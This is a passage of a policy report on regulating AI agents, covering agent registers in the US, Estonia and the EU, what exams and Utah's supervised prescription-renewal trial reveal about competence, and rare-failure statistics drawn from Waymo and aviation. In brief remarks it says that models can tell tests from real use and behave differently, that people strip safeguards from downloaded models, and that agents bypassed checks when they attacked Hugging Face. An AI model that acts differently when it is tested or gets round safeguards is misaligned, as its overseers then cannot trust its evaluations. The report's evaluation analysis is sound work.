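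When he complains, he can use the register to find out who provides the agent, and the shop can use it to prove that he authorised the purchase. Neither fact settles whether he, the shop or the agent's provider should pay to send the machine back. His privacy is also limited here, because the shop needs his address to deliver the machine.

### What governments have proposed

On 29 June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which would create a register mainly for consumer agents. The bill would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let a user's authorised agent do what the user can do there. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers.

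The draft would let the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it meets the terms. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not specify whether the provider's agents may work in the meantime. A person who runs an agent only for himself would count as a provider, so hobbyists would also have to register.

The draft sets a standard of conduct, though it requires no test of competence. Agents would have to act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions and keep records in real time. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if its agents broke these duties, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. The man with the dishwasher could argue that a prudent shopper would have asked about the size of the gap.

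Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, according to his office's announcement, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). It went to the Senate's commerce committee as S. 5051 and, like the bill on AI prescribing, will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not assign the loss when an authenticated agent makes a mistake. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than he expected.

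The June draft would also give the US standards institute NIST 180 days to identify or write technical standards for delegation credentials. The standards would cover how a platform checks an agent's registration, how a user immediately withdraws permission and how agents keep auditable records. NIST has already consulted on agent identity.

Estonia plans an official scheme for identifying AI agents. On 17 June 2026 an advisory board agreed that the country should create "AI ID codes", and Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the plan, according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Under the scheme, a person or company could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or making payments up to a set amount. At present, users may have to give an AI assistant the same access they have themselves.

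The government announced no launch date. Estonia already has a service for recording who may represent whom online, but the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* explains that AI agents require further agreements about how software may act for someone. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* mentions a draft register of AI agent codes, so officials appear to have started working out the details.

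The EU's database of high-risk AI systems will list products. Before selling a system for one of the AI Act's listed uses, such as recruitment, a provider must enter its own details and the system's name and purpose. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Most entries will be public, though not those for policing, migration and border control. The duty starts in December 2027, when the Act's deferred high-risk rules take effect.

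One entry will cover every copy of a product. A rejected job applicant could learn who made the screening software, but not which copy assessed her or what instructions the employer had given it. The agent in the lisinopril case would probably not appear there, because the EU has a separate database for medical devices.

### Incompetent agents, absent villains and privacy

The lisinopril agent could have been in good standing on any of these registers on the day it renewed the wrong drug. Supporters of registration can reply that a register at least gathers complaints under one number, so clinics and insurers can see which agents cause trouble. This works only if people report mistakes and the number keeps referring to the same system. An A-corp could replace its model overnight and keep both its number and the old model's good record.

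The public may also mistake registration for approval. In *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), Warner's office describes the FTC's list as a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", although the draft would let providers vouch for themselves at first. A plainer name and a notice that nobody has tested the agents would reduce the risk.

Criminals have no reason to register honestly. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* deals with agents that have no accountable person behind them, so nobody can be ordered to register. The usual reply is to put the duty on the businesses that such an agent needs. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, which criticizes this approach, explains that the agent has to buy computing power and move money. The firms that sell those services would face liability for dealing with an unregistered agent.

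His title recalls Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department programme that began in 2013 and pressured banks that handled payments for businesses it suspected of fraud. Critics said cautious banks also dropped lawful customers. Payment companies might similarly refuse small developers whose registration was slow or incomplete.

Refusing service also won't stop every unregistered agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited weaknesses in its systems, and agents that break in this way can bypass a registration check. An agent that operates a customer's own web browser can look like the customer, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill does not address that arrangement. Agents without access to banks may use cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency payments unless a human has authorised them. But people can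 remove such training from models they have downloaded, and Arbel and colleagues cite a public version of an OpenAI model that has lost most of its safeguards.

These gaps weaken the case for a register as a defence against crime. They matter less for the clinic or the dishwasher shop, where everyone means to obey the law and the problem is establishing who did what.

A central register of which agents act for whom could reveal what people buy, read and ask their doctors. Separate identifiers, disclosure only by legal order, and splitting the records between two bodies, as in the Chinese scheme for anonymous agents, would limit this risk. The A-corp proposal is less clear about privacy. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a credit card, whose holder's name stays with the bank unless a court orders otherwise, but they also want A-corps to tie AI actions publicly to known humans. If the ownership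 records were open, any shop that received an agent's number could look up its owner. Hadfield and colleagues add that ordinary people may have to prove more often that they are not AI agents.

Secrecy also disadvantages the person harmed. A court order would be worth seeking after a serious injury, but it would probably cost more than the amount at stake in a dispute over a $540 dishwasher. A register could deal with most small disputes by publishing the name of the agent's provider and keeping only the user's name confidential.

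## What exams and supervised trials show about an agent's competence

A register shows who provides an agent, but a regulator also needs evidence that the agent can do the job. This applies even if the regulator licenses the clinic or the physician instead of the agent, since either may rely on the agent for most of the work. The plans to license medical AI rely on exams and a period of supervised practice, both borrowed from the training of physicians. Researchers have long studied how well exams work for people. Evidence on supervised trials of AI agents is much newer, and some of the most detailed comes from Utah, where an agent has helped renew prescriptions since January 2026.

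### What a human exam predicts

A licensing exam covers a sample of what a candidate needs to know, and the examiner infers the rest. If a candidate correctly answers 70 per cent of a fair sample of questions on heart disease, she would probably get about 70 per cent of the other possible questions right. The examiner also assumes that a candidate who picks the right drug on paper will pick it for a patient, which the exam doesn't test. This assumption is reasonable for people, because they usually learn both skills during the same years of study and hospital work.

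In medicine, the assumption that exam scores reflect competence holds up fairly well. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care by international medical school graduates* (Norcini and colleagues, 2014) examined about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure. The roughly 2,500 physicians in charge had trained abroad and taken Step 2 of the US licensing exam. An extra 20 points on the exam, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 4 per cent lower risk of death, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between physicians and hospitals. If 50 in 1,000 patients died under a physician with an average score, about 48 would die under one who had scored 20 points higher.

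A larger study, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray and colleagues, 2024), covered 455,000 hospital stays of older patients treated by about 6,900 recently trained hospital physicians. Patients whose physicians scored in the top quarter on the specialty's certification exam were 8 per cent less likely to die within seven days of admission than those whose physicians scored in the bottom quarter. Neither study assigned patients to physicians at random, so part of the difference may have other causes.

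Gray and colleagues also found that the ratings residents received from their training programmes did not predict deaths. Supervisors may be reluctant to mark down people they work with every day. Both licensing plans for AI agents put great weight on a supervised period, and a supervisor's general impression of an agent could be just as uninformative.

Written exams also miss some of what patients care about. Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 Canadian physicians who had taken a clinical-skills exam in which actors played patients. Those who communicated poorly in the exam later drew more complaints to regulators, even after the researchers accounted for their written scores. The US medical licensing exam no longer includes a section with actors.

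The evidence for lawyers is weaker. *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2023) compared new Nevada lawyers' bar scores with ratings of their work by supervisors, other lawyers and judges, and found little relationship. Kinsler (2017) did find that Tennessee lawyers who had needed more attempts to pass were more likely to face discipline later. Both studies could include only people who had passed, because those who never pass have no legal work to rate. The exam may still keep out candidates who would have been much worse.

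### Why the same score means less for an AI agent

Examiners tend to leave out anything that nearly every candidate can do, because it doesn't separate strong candidates from weak ones. Medical examiners don't need to test whether a candidate would open an unread letter from a hospital. But an agent can answer a hard question about potassium and still fail at something that no examiner thought to include. The agent in the lisinopril case could have had a perfect score on all three steps of the licensing exam.

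Some of the exam may also be in the agent's training data, which can include old questions, revision guides and online discussions. A regulator could write new, secret questions, but if the agent runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives every question during the test, so the regulator would need new ones each time.

A model can also answer a question by recognising its usual form, without working through it. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct answer in 68 medical exam questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A candidate who had worked out the diagnosis should still notice that no other option fits. All six models did worse, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. The models trained to reason step by step lost the least, so current models may lose less still. People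 may also find such questions harder.

An agent's percentile on an exam also depends on which human candidates it is compared with. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored at around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th of those who passed. If the pass mark were the median human score, GPT-4 would have passed against the first group and failed against the second with the same answers. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but any plan that uses such a pass mark still has this problem.

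Exam scores are still useful for ruling out weak models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three broad abilities explained most of the differences between them, so a model that did badly on one test tended to do badly on related ones. A regulator could reasonably refuse a trial to an agent that failed a medical exam, but a pass would be a much weaker reason to let an agent work unsupervised.

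### The same model with different users

An agent's results also depend on who is using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read short accounts of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

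When the researchers gave the accounts directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in at most 34.5 per cent of cases and choosing the right level of care in at most 44.2 per cent.

The conversations suggest several reasons. People often left out important details, and some overlooked a correct suggestion among several wrong ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

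The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. A regulator that tested an agent only on simulated patients could therefore badly overestimate its competence.

The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024 and now far behind the best. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, so the gap may have narrowed. The experiment is better evidence that a regulator should test agents with their intended users than of how people would do with a chatbot today.

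GPT-4o did much better in a different setting. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covered nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where the model checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the study. The clinicians knew which facts to write down, and the software determined when to interrupt them. No one could have predicted both the Nairobi and the Oxford results from an exam of GPT-4o alone.

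### A mathematics test and a set of freelance jobs

In autumn 2026 one model scored almost perfectly on one kind of test and poorly on another. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest tier contains research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025.

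The same model scored about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a work-sample test that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. Work-sample tests use real or realistic jobs instead of exam questions. This one has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The leading score by early December 2026 was 41.3 per cent, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The best agent a year earlier scored 2.5 per cent.

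A mathematics problem has one correct answer and comes with everything needed to find it, whereas a freelance client may leave much unsaid, and one corrupted file or missing drawing can ruin an otherwise good project. Clinical and legal work is more like the freelance jobs in this respect. But many of the freelance projects involve video or three-dimensional design, so a score of 21 per cent on them doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra would get four out of five prescription renewals wrong.

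Work-sample tests can also give different results. In September 2025, a month before the Remote Labor Index appeared, OpenAI published GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses. Experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's on nearly 48 per cent of the tasks. GDPval's tasks were shorter and more clearly specified than the Index's freelance projects. A developer that could choose its own work sample would therefore have a good chance of passing. Bar examiners address this problem by surveying new lawyers' work before writing the exam, and a regulator could survey a clinic's renewals in the same way.

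Models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to a clinic. A supervised trial reduces this problem because the agent works on real cases.

### Utah's trial of a prescription agent

Utah's trial resembles the first stage of a medical residency, with physicians checking an agent's work on real patients. State and federal law do not ordinarily allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic, the company behind the agent, also sells video appointments with physicians. It signed an agreement with the state in October 2025. The state announced the trial on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for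 AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) and promised to publish the findings.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the agent to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. All the parties signed the agreement, although it is titled a draft. The agent may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including lisinopril, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

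A patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent checks the prescription against records from Surescripts, a network that tracks which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

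The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Accounts of these phases differ. In January, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed agreement set a single total for all drugs. Under that total, the agent could have left phase one after 200 renewals of blood-pressure drugs and a handful of antidepressants. The state now requires each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions separately and must approve each move to phase two, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

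Even after the change, the agreement also sets no minimum score for the agent. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but leaves whoever reads the results to decide whether they are good enough. For a later trial of an agent that treats acne, the state required at least 95 per cent agreement and initially had two independent physicians check every prescription.

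Doctronic's main evidence before the trial was its own study of 500 urgent-care appointments. The agent's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Treating a new complaint is also a different job from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the limited evidence and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation.

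### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the agent was in use. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, it argued that every renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

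The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, offered to go through the data with the board, and pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

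This answered the objection for phase one but not for the later phases, in which the agent would renew prescriptions before any physician reviewed them. The board was also right that its members should have seen the plan earlier. The state has since worked with a group of board members on this and other proposals.

Two weeks later, the state examined what information the agent lacked. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a pharmacy record lists the drugs a patient has collected, while a full medical record also includes test results, hospital discharge summaries and specialists' notes. A specialist may have stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy record, as happened in the lisinopril case.

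The office still decided not to require full records. It argued that physicians often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. By one estimate, 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary-care provider, and a strict requirement might shut many of them out. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that it record the reason if they declined both.

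The comparison with ordinary care is partly fair, because the agent may be replacing a hurried glance rather than a careful review. But the office conceded that missing information matters most for chronic conditions, the kind this agent handles. It also argued that the list excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, yet the list in the agreement includes lisinopril and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, for which physicians normally order periodic blood tests.

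### Five months of results

In May 2026, Utah released the results of the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended a renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 per cent. They considered 69 per cent of the agent's referrals appropriate and the rest, about nine of every 100 requests, overcautious.

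The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which benefits when they agree with its agent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes the sample as small, and press accounts of the results don't give the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement could be between about 86 and 94 per cent. A sample of that size could easily miss a rare but deadly mistake.

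When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. This figure favours the agent, because the second physician never saw the renewals that the first had approved and might have rejected some of them. A fairer method would send a random share of all cases to a second physician without revealing the first one's decision.

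The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a more useful comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. The state has begun an independent evaluation. If it confirms this result, the agent's decisions would be hard to distinguish from those of a physician with the same information.

However, the physicians judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered. In the lisinopril case, a reviewer would have seen that the patient had taken the drug for years and that the pharmacy record still listed it. Unless the patient had mentioned the specialist's advice, the reviewer would probably have approved the renewal, and it would have counted as a success in the trial. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent makes the error that worried the medical board most.

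Harm to patients would be more direct evidence. About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated disagreements between its agent and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team that tried to trick the agent found weaknesses, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Doctronic must report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may not connect her illness with the renewal or tell the company.

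The state did not yet have strong evidence that the agent helped patients either. People who choose to renew a prescription through an AI may be healthier, or more comfortable with technology, than those who don't. The trial also has no comparison group of patients whose own physicians renewed their prescriptions, so it can't show whether the agent makes more or fewer mistakes than physicians do.

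Several changes would make the results more informative without stopping the trial. Reviewers could check a random tenth of the renewals against patients' full medical records, with their consent, to see how often the agent missed something important. The state could follow patients for 90 days and compare their hospital admissions with those of similar patients at ordinary clinics. It could also set a pass mark before looking at the next set of results.

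The agent was still in phase one when Fierce reported on the programme seven months in. The original agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it. According to Tanner, the trial was still running in November, and a licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal. After almost a year, Utah had some evidence of how often physicians agree with the agent but none of how it performs without them.

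In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state had approved three more trials, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review. The state has also removed flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from Doctronic's list. It removed both while a physician still had to approve every renewal and could stop an unsuitable one.

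### What each kind of test can verify

Officials in Utah are considering a "digital residency" as one long-term model for regulating medical AI. The trial so far suggests that a residency would need other tests alongside it. For example, an exam is cheap enough to repeat every week, and a simulation can include dangerous cases that may not come up in a trial of 250 patients.

| Type of test | What it can verify | What it cannot verify |
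|---|---|---|
| Knowledge exam | The agent answers clearly stated questions correctly | Whether it notices missing information, or how it does with real users |
| Simulation | How it handles rare or dangerous situations, with no risk to patients | Whether real patients and records resemble the simulated ones |
| Work sample | The quality of finished work on realistic jobs | How well it does other jobs, or whether the work causes harm later |
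| Supervised trial | How it works with real clients, records and staff in one setting | Rare harms, errors hidden from the reviewers, or performance once review stops |
| Monitoring after release | Results across many users, including faults that appear only at some sites | Safety before anyone relies on it, or harm that nobody reports |

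## How much testing rare failures require, and when an update voids the result

Utah's agreement with Doctronic would let the company's AI agent renew prescriptions without prior physician review once physicians have checked the first 250. The reviewers had questions about some of the early renewals, but even 250 flawless ones would have been weak evidence of safety. An agent that made a serious mistake in one in a hundred cases would still have about an 8 per cent chance of completing 250 without one.

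### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it handles n cases in a row correctly is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound on p, statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n cases without a failure, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a complication rate of zero. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

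The table applies the rule to an AI agent and assumes that a physician needs five minutes to check each case.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Physician hours to check the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 25,000 |

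If one failure occurs in n test cases, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A regulator that wanted to rule out rates above one in 10,000 would then need about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to poor decisions when people rely on it later, and recommends combining the clean run with other evidence. If similar agents had made one serious mistake in 5,000 renewals, 250 clean cases would not be a reason to think a new agent was much worse. A regulator that treated the 1.2 per cent bound as the likely rate might reject an agent that was safer than the physicians it would replace. But somebody has to decide which earlier agents are similar enough to count,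 and the developer has an interest in choosing those with good records.

### Miles and flight hours

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Automotive Fleet.

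This test would also reject many good fleets. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A fleet ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, would require three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need more than 340 years. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the early 1990s, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by calculating how long testers would wait to see one failure. If the chance of failure were one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies of the software at once would wait 114 years on average.

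They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that a computer can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from about 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. AI agents that renew prescriptions have some of this advantage, because a developer can run thousands of simulated renewals at the same time. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer was right. Checking 30,000 renewals would take 2,500 hours and, at $150 an hour, cost $375,000.

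### What driverless cars have established

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it doesn't meet their test, which allows no deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo still considers its mileage too small to support a separate conclusion about deaths.

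Less severe crashes happen more often, so fewer miles are enough to compare them. Waymo publishes the difference between its own crashes and those it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from those figures.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
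| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Luck is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if Waymo's true rate of serious crashes were three times the observed rate, it would still be about 85 per cent below the human rate. The reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was greatest at intersections, at 96 per cent, but only 48 per cent for rear-end crashes.

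Waymo did this analysis itself, though it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the data. An independent study by IIHS, a safety institute funded by car insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for humans, but the sample was small.

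Together, these figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on ordinary streets in a few warm or mild cities. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare, and none of the cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results can't be extended to the driverless trucks on Texas highways, or even to other robotaxis. Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

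The average driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act instead uses careful and competent drivers as its standard. Waymo can't yet use crash rates to compare its cars with those drivers, because nobody knows how many miles alert and sober people drive.

### When clean cases mislead

Waymo's figures combine all of its software releases. Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that conclusions from accident-free driving assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same. The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent, and all of these assumptions can fail for AI agents.

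Cases from the same clinic are not independent if the clinic's set-up determines whether the agent fails. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 renewals without a serious mistake, 1,000 at each of 30 clinics. If mistakes occurred at random, the regulator could rule out a rate above one in 10,000. But if the agent fails wherever letters arrive as scanned images, the relevant sample is 30 clinics. By the rule of three, the agent could still fail at up to 10 per cent of clinics. For this kind of failure, 100 renewals at each of 300 clinics would be far better evidence than 1,000 at each of 30, for the same number of reviews.

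Conditions also change. A pharmacy might replace its software, a new drug might interact badly with an old one, or patients might learn which answers get them a renewal without an appointment. Kalra and Paddock's cars would face similar problems if a city redesigned its junctions.

### The same error in every copy

Suppose one physician in a thousand wrongly believes that lisinopril is safe for patients with high potassium. Her mistake would endanger her own patients, and a pharmacist or colleague might catch it. If a thousand physicians who each handle 10,000 renewals a year all used the same AI agent instead, the same error in the agent would affect every renewal in which potassium mattered, out of 10 million a year.

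If the agent also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding the false belief, it would make the same number of bad renewals on average as the physicians. But the physicians would almost certainly cause a small amount of harm, whereas the agent would probably cause none but could cause an enormous amount. Testers can learn about the profession by sampling a hundred physicians, but they would still be testing only one agent if they tested a hundred copies of it.

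Asking a different model for a second opinion helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one large set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Butler and Finelli had similar doubts about safety systems that rely on several separately written programs, because nobody could establish that the programs would fail independently.

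Waymo had a fault of this kind in 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. An older feature kept the cars from blocking buses, and the new predictions sometimes triggered it at the wrong moment. Cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

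No collisions resulted, but police issued 12 citations. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known incident on 22 September, and the company installed a correction in every car between 5 and 17 November. Correcting every copy of the software within two weeks is an advantage over retraining thousands of people.

But the correction may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether it had worked, because most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Some of the later incidents may have other causes. In the Austin case of January 2026, for example, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off.

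Waymo's crash record remained good throughout this period, but the miles its cars drove before August 2025 could not have revealed a fault that first appeared in the August release.

### What counts as the same system

An AI agent can change in more ways than a car's software, and several of them are outside the developer's control.

| What changes | Example | What earlier tests still support | What needs testing again |
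|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer moves to a newer model | The test cases and their correct answers | The agent's performance on all of its tasks |
| The instructions | The clinic tells the agent to refer fewer patients to physicians | What the model knows about drugs | When it renews, refuses or refers |
| The tools | The agent gains access to hospital letters | Its handling of cases that don't use the new tool | Whether it finds, reads and acts on the new information |
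| The site | A second clinic installs the same agent | Performance where records and patients are similar | The connections to local records, and a sample of local cases |

A small change to the instructions can matter more than a new model. If a clinic told its agent to treat missing records as a reason to continue a drug, a perfect earlier result on refusing doubtful renewals would mean little. The configured system should therefore count as the same only if nothing has changed that could plausibly alter a decision within the licence's scope. A new logo on the screen would not make it a different system.

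Using the record of earlier versions to predict the next one's failure rate may still require too much testing, even if each version corrected known faults. Butler and Finelli examined statistical models that make this kind of prediction. In one experiment they analysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first bug was removed and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Each remaining bug was rarer and took longer to find. Reaching aviation's standard would have required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. The predictions also rely on corrections introducing no new faults, but Waymo's August release introduced some.

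### How often a licence would lapse

According to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. That is about one model every 12 days. If a clinic always used the newest model and its licence covered only one version, the licence would lapse about 30 times a year at that rate.

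Few clinics would update that often. The four models were not all replacements for one another, and a clinic could keep an older version for as long as the developer offered it. If the developer withdrew each version after a year, the licence would lapse once a year. But a clinic that kept an old version would miss improvements, including fixes for dangerous faults.

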